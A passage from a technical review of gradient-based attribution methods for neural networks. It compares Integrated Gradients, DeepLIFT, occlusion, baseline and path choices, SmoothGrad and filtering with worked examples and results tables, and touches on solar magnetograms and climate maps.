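Integrated Gradients has an advantage over patch occlusion, which fails the dummy property because of its blur. Its only advantage over Occlusion-1 is completeness, the only row of the table in which the two methods differ.

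Several of the requirements are weaker than their names suggest. Sensitivity applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single pixel, which almost never happens with photographs. Symmetry applies only to pixels that can be swapped without changing the score, and few pairs of pixels meet that condition in a network that detects shapes. Linearity is more useful in practice because it means that subtracting one class's map from another's explains the difference between their scores.

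The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method that uses a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give counterexamples whose path is straight whenever two symmetric inputs have equal values and equal baselines, and bends otherwise. They restore uniqueness among paths on which no pixel's value reverses direction by adding another axiom, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

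A method can satisfy every condition in the table and still give zero to a pixel that matters. For S = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, so integrated gradients gives it 1 and gives x₂ 0. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. If x₂ were 0.99 instead of 3, it would receive all the credit and x₁ none. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the variables from their baseline to their actual values, gives 0.5 to each at (1, 3). Sundararajan and his co-authors call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective, while Shrikumar and colleagues consider the zero misleading. Shrikumar's objection is stronger for someone who wants to know where the evidence lies. Max pooling similarly passes on only one of several neighbouring responses, so a slight change in brightness can move the credit from one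 to another.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the axioms make the attributions consistent for a given baseline and path but do not show that either was a good choice.

### DeepLIFT, an approximation in one pass

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, replaces the walk along the line with a comparison of its two ends. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input and records the value z that enters each ReLU, or other nonlinear unit, in both runs. In the backward pass it then uses the ratio

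(change in the unit's output) / (change in z)

in place of the gradient. This is its Rescale rule. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. DeepLIFT gives 0.5 to each input, exactly like Integrated Gradients, and it does the same for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The match is exact here because there is only one ReLU. Its input changes at a constant rate along the line, so the ratio between the ends equals the average gradient. With several layers, DeepLIFT multiplies the average gradients of successive units, and a product of averages is generally not the average of the products. Sundararajan and his co-authors show the consequence with two formulas for the same function:

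ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both formulas give 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both. DeepLIFT assigns the same values for the first formula but 2 and −1 for the second, so it violates implementation invariance. In the second formula, the inner ReLU for x₁ is active on the last two thirds of the line from the baseline to the input, and the outer ReLU only on the last half. DeepLIFT compares only the endpoints, where the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so it does not account for the dip below zero in between.

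Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT agreed closely with Integrated Gradients on most of the networks they tested. It failed on a recurrent network, a type that processes sequences, whose units multiply signals. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), which has a score of 2 at (3, 1). Their formulation of DeepLIFT assigns 2 to each input, a total of 4, while Integrated Gradients assigns 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to the score. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to pass contributions back through max pooling, which many image classifiers contain.

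DeepLIFT is a reasonable substitute for Integrated Gradients when speed matters and the network is simple. However, the guarantees of Integrated Gradients do not automatically apply to DeepLIFT, even when the two methods produce similar maps.

### From attributions to a picture

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel of a colour photograph three attributions, one per colour channel, which must be combined into one value for a heatmap. Ancona and colleagues add the three, which preserves completeness but lets opposite values cancel. A pixel with +0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue then gets 0, as if the network had not used it. Adding absolute values gives the same pixel 0.6, but the map's values no longer add up to the change in score.

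The sign of an attribution raises a similar problem. Sundararajan and his co-authors examined a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and showed positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The rims of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. With absolute values, both rim and interior would have looked like evidence for the disease. In a magnetogram, the pixel values also have signs. With a zero baseline, a pixel with a negative field and a negative average gradient gets a positive attribution, so readers can easily mistake attribution colours for magnetic polarity.

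Discarding the signs of attributions can reverse the result of a test. In a workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to that paper, traced the result to two choices. The test compared absolute values, and it included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image and get zero attribution from any network when the baseline is black. Restoring the signs reduced the rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps to 0. Keeping absolute values but excluding the black pixels reduced it to about 0.4.

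The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the same for both networks. Bright pixels tend to get large absolute attributions even when the gradients are random, so part of the sharp detail in such a map comes from the image itself. Captum can leave the factor out and return only the average gradient, but the attributions then lose completeness. Some pictures in the 2017 paper multiply the photograph by the attributions for display, which adds the image's detail a second time.

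Rescaling and clipping come last. If software stretches every map so that its smallest value is black and its largest white, a map that explains a change of 0.01 in the score looks as strong as one that explains a change of 10. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets values below the 80th percentile to a single lower bound and values above the 99th to a single upper bound, then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. In a map of 128 by 128 pixels, this blanks about 13,100 pixels, including the most negative ones if the map is signed, and gives the top 164 the same colour. The clipped map looks concentrated whatever the network did, since even a map of random noise would have 80 percent of its pixels blank.

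## The choice of baseline and path

The baseline and the path change the attributions themselves, unlike rescaling and clipping, which change only how a map looks. Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however large its gradient, because the method multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ.

With a black baseline, black pixels receive no attribution, and a baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. The paper also describes a hypothetical network that predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it gets an attribution of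 zero.

On a straight-line path, Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the two images' scores among the pixels that change between them. A black pixel is the same in the photograph and the black baseline, so its zero attribution is not a numerical error. The problem arises because the baseline uses black to represent missing information, but black is also the colour of the whale in the photograph.

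### Which difference the map explains

By completeness, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), so changing the baseline can change both their total and their distribution over the image. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that even in a linear model, pixel i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), and that the familiar attribution wᵢxᵢ assumes a baseline of zero.

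They demonstrate the effect with a small network that takes a climate model's map of surface temperatures for one year, with 10,512 pixels. It estimates that year's global mean temperature, averaged over many simulations. The averaging removes natural fluctuations and leaves the effect of outside causes such as greenhouse gases. For one map of 2022, the network's output is 15.4 °C. Integrated Gradients gave these results for four baselines:

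| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | 55° S to 55° N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

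All four maps explain the same output of the same network. The Himalayas matter a great deal when 2022 is compared with the nineteenth century, but not when it is compared with a planet at 0 °C. Attribution also depends on more than the size of the change in the input. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but received little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that this is because temperatures there vary too much naturally to be a reliable sign of global warming.

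The 1850–1880 baseline is an earlier state of the same planet. Flare researchers have likewise used the first frame of an image sequence as the baseline, so that the map shows how changes since then affect the prediction. If an active region was already complex in the first frame and did not change, every pixel gets zero attribution, even if the network predicts a flare with high probability.

Mamalakis and colleagues recommend trying several baselines for regression, where the network outputs a quantity. For classification, they consider one neutral baseline sufficient because the classes already provide the alternatives. A baseline is neutral if the network assigns all classes about the same probability. This advice seems too strict for classifiers of physical data, because a forecaster may want to know why a flare is likely at all or why it is more likely than yesterday, and these questions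 need different baselines.

### What zero means in physical data

The physical meaning of an all-zero baseline depends on the input's units and preprocessing. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.1 for each degree at a certain pixel, and the pixel is at 20 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, the pixel contributes 2. If an equivalent network takes its inputs in kelvin, a baseline of zero means absolute zero, and the pixel contributes 29.3. Converting the baseline from 0 °C to 273.15 K along with the input restores the contribution to 2.

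Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) examine the choice of baseline in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified, chaotic form of convection. In the raw variables, the all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits. Researchers often standardise inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes zero the mean state. The map then explains a departure from average conditions, which is easier to interpret, but the mean may also be a state that never occurs. For forecasts, Higgs, Jones and colleagues suggest using the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions), depending on the aim.

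Some methods don't let the user choose a baseline. Multiplying the input by the gradient implies a baseline of zero, as does the usual form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backward through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. Comparing such a map with an Integrated Gradients map that uses another baseline does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the baseline.

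In a magnetogram, zero means no measured magnetic field, so a zero baseline is a natural way to represent absence for a network that detects strong or complicated fields. But the field also passes through zero at the polarity inversion line, the boundary between positive and negative field in an active region. With a zero baseline, pixels on that line tend to get attributions close to zero even if the network depends on them. The attribution for the boundary then goes to the stronger fields on either side.

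### Blurred, random and data baselines

For photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. The maximum-distance baseline gives each pixel the permitted value furthest from its own, so no pixel can match its baseline. However, this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy removes detail in a way that is easy to understand, but pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change and may receive little attribution. Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some of its pixels match the input by chance and leave gaps in the map. Averaging the maps from several noise images fills these gaps.

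Expected Gradients averages over real images instead. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + a(x − b))

where each term uses a random training image b and a random a between 0 and 1. One gradient per term is enough, so 100 terms cover 100 baselines for the price of a single 100-step Integrated Gradients map. With enough terms, the attributions add up to the score of the input minus the average score of the training images.

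Expected Gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, mostly by less than 5 percent. Sturmfels and colleagues note that Expected Gradients needs more samples to converge, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises it for often assigning too much importance to irrelevant background.

Averaging over baselines can still give zero attribution to a pixel that equals the mean baseline. In a linear model, the average attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of bᵢ), the same as with a single baseline at the mean, so such a pixel always gets zero. It can get a nonzero average attribution only if the network is nonlinear. For example, if S = x² and the baselines are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a pixel at x = 0 equals the mean baseline, but its average attribution is −1/3, because its own score is 0 and the baselines' scores average 1/3.

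Tests have not settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that baselines made from training images or uniform noise did well, as did the blurred baseline. It did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared maps with regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing a black baseline with the average over two random baselines raised agreement from 0.655 to 0.689 for ordinary photographs but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 for images of the retina. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) used four random baselines and found almost no difference from black for either kind of image. Agreement with human markings measures plausibility,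 so neither result shows which baseline produces the maps most faithful to the network.

### What a different path can change

Completeness holds along any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not only a straight line, so changing the path between these two images does not change the total attribution. Kavak and Wachinger describe every path as a straight line plus a deviation from it. The deviation moves attribution between pixels, and the gains and losses cancel exactly.

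Their example is S = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight-line path gives each pixel 1/2. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 before x₂ moves, the score stays at 0 during that step, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The order matters because the two pixels interact. In an additive model, where the score is a sum of separate functions gᵢ(xᵢ), pixel i gets gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ) on every path.

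The path also determines whether a pixel that matches the baseline colour can receive attribution. If every pixel moves only toward its final value, a matching pixel never changes and gets zero. A path that takes pixels outside the range between their baseline and final values can give a matching pixel nonzero attribution.

In the same function, suppose that x₁ is 0 in both images while x₂ goes from 0 to 1, so the score is 0 at both ends. The straight line gives 0 to both pixels. A detour that raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1, and finally returns x₁ to 0 gives −1 to x₁ and +1 to x₂. These values show that the pixels interact, but they are large, opposing contributions even though the score is the same at both ends.

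### Blur IG and Guided IG

Xu and colleagues' Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it step by step. At each step, it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel's value and adds the result to the pixel's total. For example, a black pixel on a bright background might have the values 0.40, 0.25 and 0 in three successive images, with gradients of −2 and −1 over the two steps. Its attribution is (−0.15)(−2) + (−0.25)(−1) = 0.55, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give it zero.

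Xu and colleagues chose Gaussian blur because increasing the blur only removes structure, whereas mixing a photograph with noise can create bright or dark spots that weren't there. They blame such spots for false highlights in a map of a starfish. In a photograph of an eggnog carton, Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which supports the Blur IG map.

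The path also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up as the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, it built up between 3 and 0, probably because distinguishing dog breeds takes fine detail.

In practice, Blur IG uses the most blurred image as its baseline, although Xu and colleagues say the method needs none. The user still has to decide how strong the blur should be. The paper also acknowledges that Blur IG favours shape, whereas Integrated Gradients favours colours that contrast with the baseline.

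Guided IG keeps the baseline and input images of Integrated Gradients but changes the order in which pixels move from one to the other. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace part of the speckle in Integrated Gradients maps to irrelevant pixels with large gradients along the straight path between the two images. At each step, Guided IG considers the pixels that have not yet reached their input values and moves only the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk.

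Such a path can stray far from the straight line, so the user can force it through evenly spaced anchor points on the line. For the retinal images, agreement with human markings was 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors, compared with 0.833 for Integrated Gradients. For ordinary photographs, the version without anchors did best, at 0.712, compared with 0.696 with 20 anchors and 0.655 for Integrated Gradients.

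Guided IG moves every pixel only toward its final value, so pixels that already match the baseline colour still receive no attribution. It also loses linearity, because each class score has its own gradients and therefore its own path. A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. Kapishnikov and colleagues define noise as the total absolute contribution along the path, which is also large when a network combines a lot of evidence for and against a class.

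### Paths from generative models

A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim copies of the photograph, and a line from noise passes through grainy copies. A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to these images. Several methods therefore use a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, to choose the intermediate images.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) follows the shortest curve between two images in the compressed representation that a generative model has learned. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further variants, including one that combines such a representation with Guided IG. Another, DDPath, uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. Kavak and Wachinger found that DDPath's published algorithm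 averages the gradients without multiplying them by the changes in the pixels. For S = x, with x going from 0 to 0.5, it gives an attribution of 1 instead of 0.5, which violates completeness.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a flow model, which carries noise images to photographs along continuous paths. Their ideal is optimal transport, which pairs noise images with photographs to minimize the average squared distance between them. Each path is then a straight line. Kavak and Wachinger stress that in this case the method reduces to Integrated Gradients from a specially chosen noise image, and any benefit must come from the baseline. A trained flow model only approximates the ideal, so its paths still bend.

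### Separating the effect of the baseline from that of the path

Generated paths usually start from noise and Integrated Gradients usually starts from a black image, so comparing them directly changes both the baseline and the path. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two effects in experiments on three datasets: 1,000 general photographs, 1,480 photographs of cats and dogs, and 1,020 of flowers. They used two networks for each dataset, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2. They compared 15 methods on nine metrics: five for faithfulness, three for overlap with the object (only on the two datasets that mark the object), and one for class sensitivity.

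The table gives three of these metrics, averaged over the six settings. Deletion is the average probability of the class as pixels are removed in order of attribution, and insertion is the average as they are restored. Class similarity compares the maps for the correct class and a random other class, and a value of 1 means they are identical. The noise baselines are random values centred on mid-grey.

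| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.530 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| Generated path, diffusion model | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| Generated path, flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
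| Straight line, 1 noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| 16 random paths, 1 noise baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.545 |
| Straight lines, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

To isolate the effect of the path, Kavak and Wachinger kept the two end images of each generated path and replaced the curve between them with a straight line. For the diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and the generated path in 3. For the flow model, the straight line was significantly better in 10 comparisons and the generated path in 13, with no significant difference in the other 25.

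The flow model's paths won on monotonicity correlation in all six settings. This metric divides the pixels into 48 groups by attribution and checks whether the ranking of the groups matches the ranking of their effects on the output. The flow model also won twice each on deletion and insertion, and once each on a second correlation metric and two measures of overlap with the object. The diffusion model's three wins were on monotonicity correlation and the same two overlap measures.

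A generator also computes a noise image for each photograph. When Kavak and Wachinger swapped these noise images between photographs, the deletion score improved in all 12 combinations of setting and generator. Matching each baseline to its photograph therefore did not help on that metric.

The best row of the table took 1,600 gradient steps per image, 16 times as many as a standard map. Compared with a black baseline, a single noise baseline with the standard 100 steps gives most of the improvement in deletion, while most of the improvement in insertion comes from averaging over baselines. Averaging over random paths from one noise baseline also helped, so the path has some effect, but averaging over baselines did better on all nine metrics with the same number of gradient steps.

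The removal tests may favour noise baselines because they filled removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which for the general photographs is close to the mid-grey at the centre of the noise. In a linear model, filling a pixel with that colour lowers the score by almost exactly the pixel's average attribution over noise baselines, whereas a black baseline gives a different attribution.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a related result for linear models. Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods when the deletion test fills pixels with zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when the test adds random noise to the pixels. A match between baseline and fill value does not explain every result, however. Expected Gradients uses training images as baselines, and their average is the mean colour, but it still had a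 worse deletion score than a single noise image used as the baseline.

Class similarity involves no fill value. On ResNet-50, it was 0.9999 for deconvolution and 0.980 for guided backpropagation, so their maps hardly depended on the class being explained. Even so, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 78 and 84 percent of images, respectively. Straightening the generated paths lowered class similarity in all six settings for the flow model and in five for the diffusion model. Low class similarity alone does not show that maps are faithful, since two maps of random noise would also differ.

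Kavak and Wachinger did not include an occlusion method among the 15 they tested, so their results do not show how Integrated Gradients, with any baseline, compares with occlusion. They also did not test paths through compressed representations, such as those used in Manifold Integrated Gradients.

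## How fine a pixel-level map really is

An Integrated Gradients map has one value per pixel, whichever baseline and path it uses. This sets its grid resolution, but its effective resolution also depends on whether differences between neighbouring values reflect how the network uses those pixels. In the two-source example, Integrated Gradients separated the sources perfectly, but the function contained at most one ReLU. In maps of deep networks, neighbouring pixels on the same surface often get very different values, sometimes with opposite signs. If this speckle is meaningless, a reader has to average over a neighbourhood to learn anything, and the width of that neighbourhood limits the effective resolution.

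### Why neighbouring pixels get such different values

A function can be almost straight and still have an erratic gradient. For example, S = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and is negative for about 47 percent of all x, even though the function rises overall.

In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. A classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but its gradients for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed sharply.

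Depth makes gradients less consistent from one input to another. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) analysed networks with random weights. In these networks, a typical input activates half the ReLUs in each layer, and a second typical input activates half of those. A route through the network contributes to both gradients only if every unit on it is active for both inputs, so the correlation between the gradients halves with each layer. It is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

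Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this loss. With them, the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L, or 0.056 after ten layers. If the network also normalises its responses and multiplies what each layer adds by 0.1, the correlation is still about 0.7 after 100 layers.

These figures show that a gradient at one image can be a poor guide to the gradient at another, especially in a deep network without skip connections. They do not predict speckle directly, because they compare gradients at different inputs rather than at neighbouring pixels in one map. They also describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

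Max pooling creates speckle within a single map. When a gradient of 1 arrives at a 2 by 2 block, max pooling passes all of it to the largest response and nothing to the other three, whereas average pooling passes 0.25 to each. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet-50. The amount jumped at the max-pooling layers, where a checkerboard pattern appeared, and fell when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. In another network, VGG16, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also reduced the fine detail.

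Untrained networks produced much the same pattern, so some of the speckle comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it has learned.

Another source of noise is the network's response to features that are irrelevant to its task. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) replaced a 10 by 10 corner of every training photograph with random values and trained a classifier on the altered images. The corner held no information about the label, but the gradient there was not zero. They argue that irrelevant features still activate ReLUs, which lets the gradient through, and that repeated multiplication amplifies it on the way back to the image.

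The gradient in such maps is correct, although Kim and colleagues call the maps untruthful. Changing those pixels would change the score a little, even though they do not help identify the object. The experiment shows that a map of what influences the network can differ from a map of what is useful for the task.

### Why averaging along the path does not remove the speckle

For a function of one variable, Integrated Gradients averages out the ripple in the gradient. The average gradient of S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) from 0 to 1 is S(1) − S(0), or about 1.008. With many pixels, completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so one background pixel can get +3 and another −3 without changing that sum.

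If the gradients at successive points on the path were unrelated, averaging 50 of them would shrink the speckle by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50. Kapishnikov and colleagues, who developed Guided IG to avoid this noise, found that the gradients tend to correlate, so their effects on irrelevant pixels can accumulate. They also found that the gradient was about ten times as large as the rate at which the score changed along the path, so most of each gradient describes changes to the image that don't occur along it. In one example, the score barely changed after the first 30 percent of the path, but the gradients remained large.

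Ancona and colleagues report that all the gradient-based methods they tested on InceptionV3, including Integrated Gradients, poorly predicted whether pixels raised or lowered the network's score. These maps also vary more than occlusion maps, but that is weaker evidence that they are unreliable, because the patch blurs occlusion maps whatever the network does.

### Whether the speckle is information

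Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that grainy gradients reflect a real reliance on fine detail. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLUs whose kink they had rounded off to different degrees. To measure graininess, they used the expected frequency of a map:

EF = ∫ ω P(ω) dω

Here P(ω) is the map's power at spatial frequency ω, so fine detail raises EF. On three sets of images, EF rose as the rounded units approached ordinary ReLUs, which means that sharp transitions in the network produce grainy maps.

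Muzellec and colleagues conclude instead that the gradient's fine detail is mostly noise. They removed it and used what remained to predict how the network's output changes near an image. The error was close to that of the full gradient and much lower than with a shuffled gradient or no gradient.

Both findings can be correct, because the fine detail matters for some changes to the image and cancels out for others. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5 and −4. Raising both pixels by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and replacing both gradients with their average of 0.5 gives the same prediction. Raising only the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5, but the averaged gradients predict an increase of only 0.05.

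Someone looking for the smallest change that fools a network needs the speckle in a pixel-level map, but a solar physicist who wants to know which structure led to a forecast usually does not, because physical structures cover many pixels.

### Sharpness that comes from the image

In an Integrated Gradients map, the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) can create edges that are absent from the gradient. Suppose the baseline is black and the average gradient is 0.1 on both sides of a boundary between black and white. The attributions are then 0 on the black side and 0.1 on the white side, so the map has a perfectly sharp edge. Smilkov and colleagues warn about this effect, and Ancona and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the sharpness in such maps comes from the image.

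Occlusion-1 has the same property. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero fill value, a pixel's attribution equals its value multiplied by the average gradient of the output with respect to that pixel, as that pixel alone goes from zero to its actual value. A crisp outline in either map may therefore just reproduce an edge in the photograph.

Comparing the map with the average gradient before multiplication shows where the detail comes from. An outline that appears only after multiplication is not evidence that the network located the edge that precisely.

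### SmoothGrad and filtered gradients

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient g over n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + eₖ), for k = 1 to n

Each eₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. In the one-variable example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes the ripple and leaves a gradient of 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

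SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, not over neighbouring pixels, so it need not blur the map. With enough samples, it gives the exact gradient of the network's average score over those copies, rather than of its score on the original image. The map therefore includes any unusual effects of the noise on the score. Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients multiplies the number of gradients to compute, so 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each require 2,500.

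Some of the noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages over contain impossible pixel values. For a black pixel, half the samples fall below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62 percent of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such values.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, blocks the backward signal at each ReLU unit unless the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. In their main comparison, only the top 2 percent of these products passed, and the background of the maps was almost empty. However, the result is no longer a gradient, and because RectGrad discards weak signals, it cannot show when a network relies on many of them combined.

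FORGrad, from Muzellec and colleagues, removes detail finer than a chosen limit from the gradient before calculating the map. They chose the limit separately for each network and method, using 1,280 photographs, to maximise the insertion score minus the deletion score. The table gives this difference on other photographs, and a higher value is better. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

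| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients, filtered gradient | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered gradient | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering helped Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 but hurt it on ConvNeXt. Filtering could not have lowered the score on the photographs used to choose the limit, because the options included not filtering. For ConvNeXt, the best limit on those photographs evidently did not carry over to others.

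In the tests above, which replaced removed pixels with zero, Integrated Gradients beat occlusion on all three networks even without filtering. But when Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.06 on ResNet-50, or 0.07 with filtering, while occlusion stayed at 0.20.

Filtering the gradient before multiplying it by the image raised the ResNet-50 score to 0.31, while filtering the finished Integrated Gradients map raised it only to 0.26. But filtering the finished map preserves the total attribution that completeness requires, provided the filter leaves the map's average unchanged. Filtering the gradient first generally does not preserve this total. It can also produce a map that looks sharp even though the filtered gradient contains only broad patches, because the multiplication by the image comes afterwards.

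### Blurring Integrated Gradients maps

Averaging neighbouring attributions is the remedy that requires the least computation, because it needs no further passes through the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested it in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, using 448 by 448 pixel images, each made of four photographs of different classes. They measured localization as the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform map would score 0.25.

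A made-up example shows why blurring can help so much. Suppose the correct photograph contains attributions of +6 and −4, and each of the other three contains +5 and −5. The correct photograph then has 6/21, or 29 percent, of the positive attribution, barely more than the 25 percent expected by chance. Averaging each pair adds no information to the map, but it leaves +1 in the correct photograph and 0 in the others, so the correct photograph now has 100 percent of the positive attribution.

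On VGG19, localization improved as Rao and colleagues blurred the attribution maps with wider kernels. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. Blurring also improved Integrated Gradients maps on ResNet-18.

Gradient times input, which uses only the gradient at the image itself, improved on VGG19 but not on ResNet-18, and it did not improve consistently on a version of VGG19 with batch normalization. Batch normalization centres a layer's responses around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this scrambles the signs of the contributions, so local sums no longer separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

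They also checked whether Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM succeeded on the same images, by calculating the rank correlation between their localization scores. The standard deviation of each blur is a quarter of the kernel width, so two equal, isolated peaks merge when they are less than about half a kernel width apart:

| Kernel width (pixels) | Equal peaks merge below (pixels) | Correlation, VGG19 | Correlation, ResNet-152 |
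|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 16.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 129 | 64.5 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 257 | 128.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The blurring kernel with which Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM merges peaks up to 128 pixels apart, more than half the width of one of the four photographs. With that much blurring, Integrated Gradients loses the fine detail that was supposed to be its advantage over patch occlusion. Blurring also spreads attribution across the borders between photographs, which lowered the scores in a test where the other photographs could not affect the output.

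The task only required finding the correct quarter of the image, and greater precision earned no extra credit. Integrated Gradients maps may therefore need less blur for other tasks.

### How to measure effective resolution

The most direct test of a map's resolution uses two marks a known distance apart. A researcher could train a network on images whose labels depend on two small marks, confirm that changing each mark changes the score, and then move the marks closer together until the map no longer reliably shows two peaks with a dip between them.

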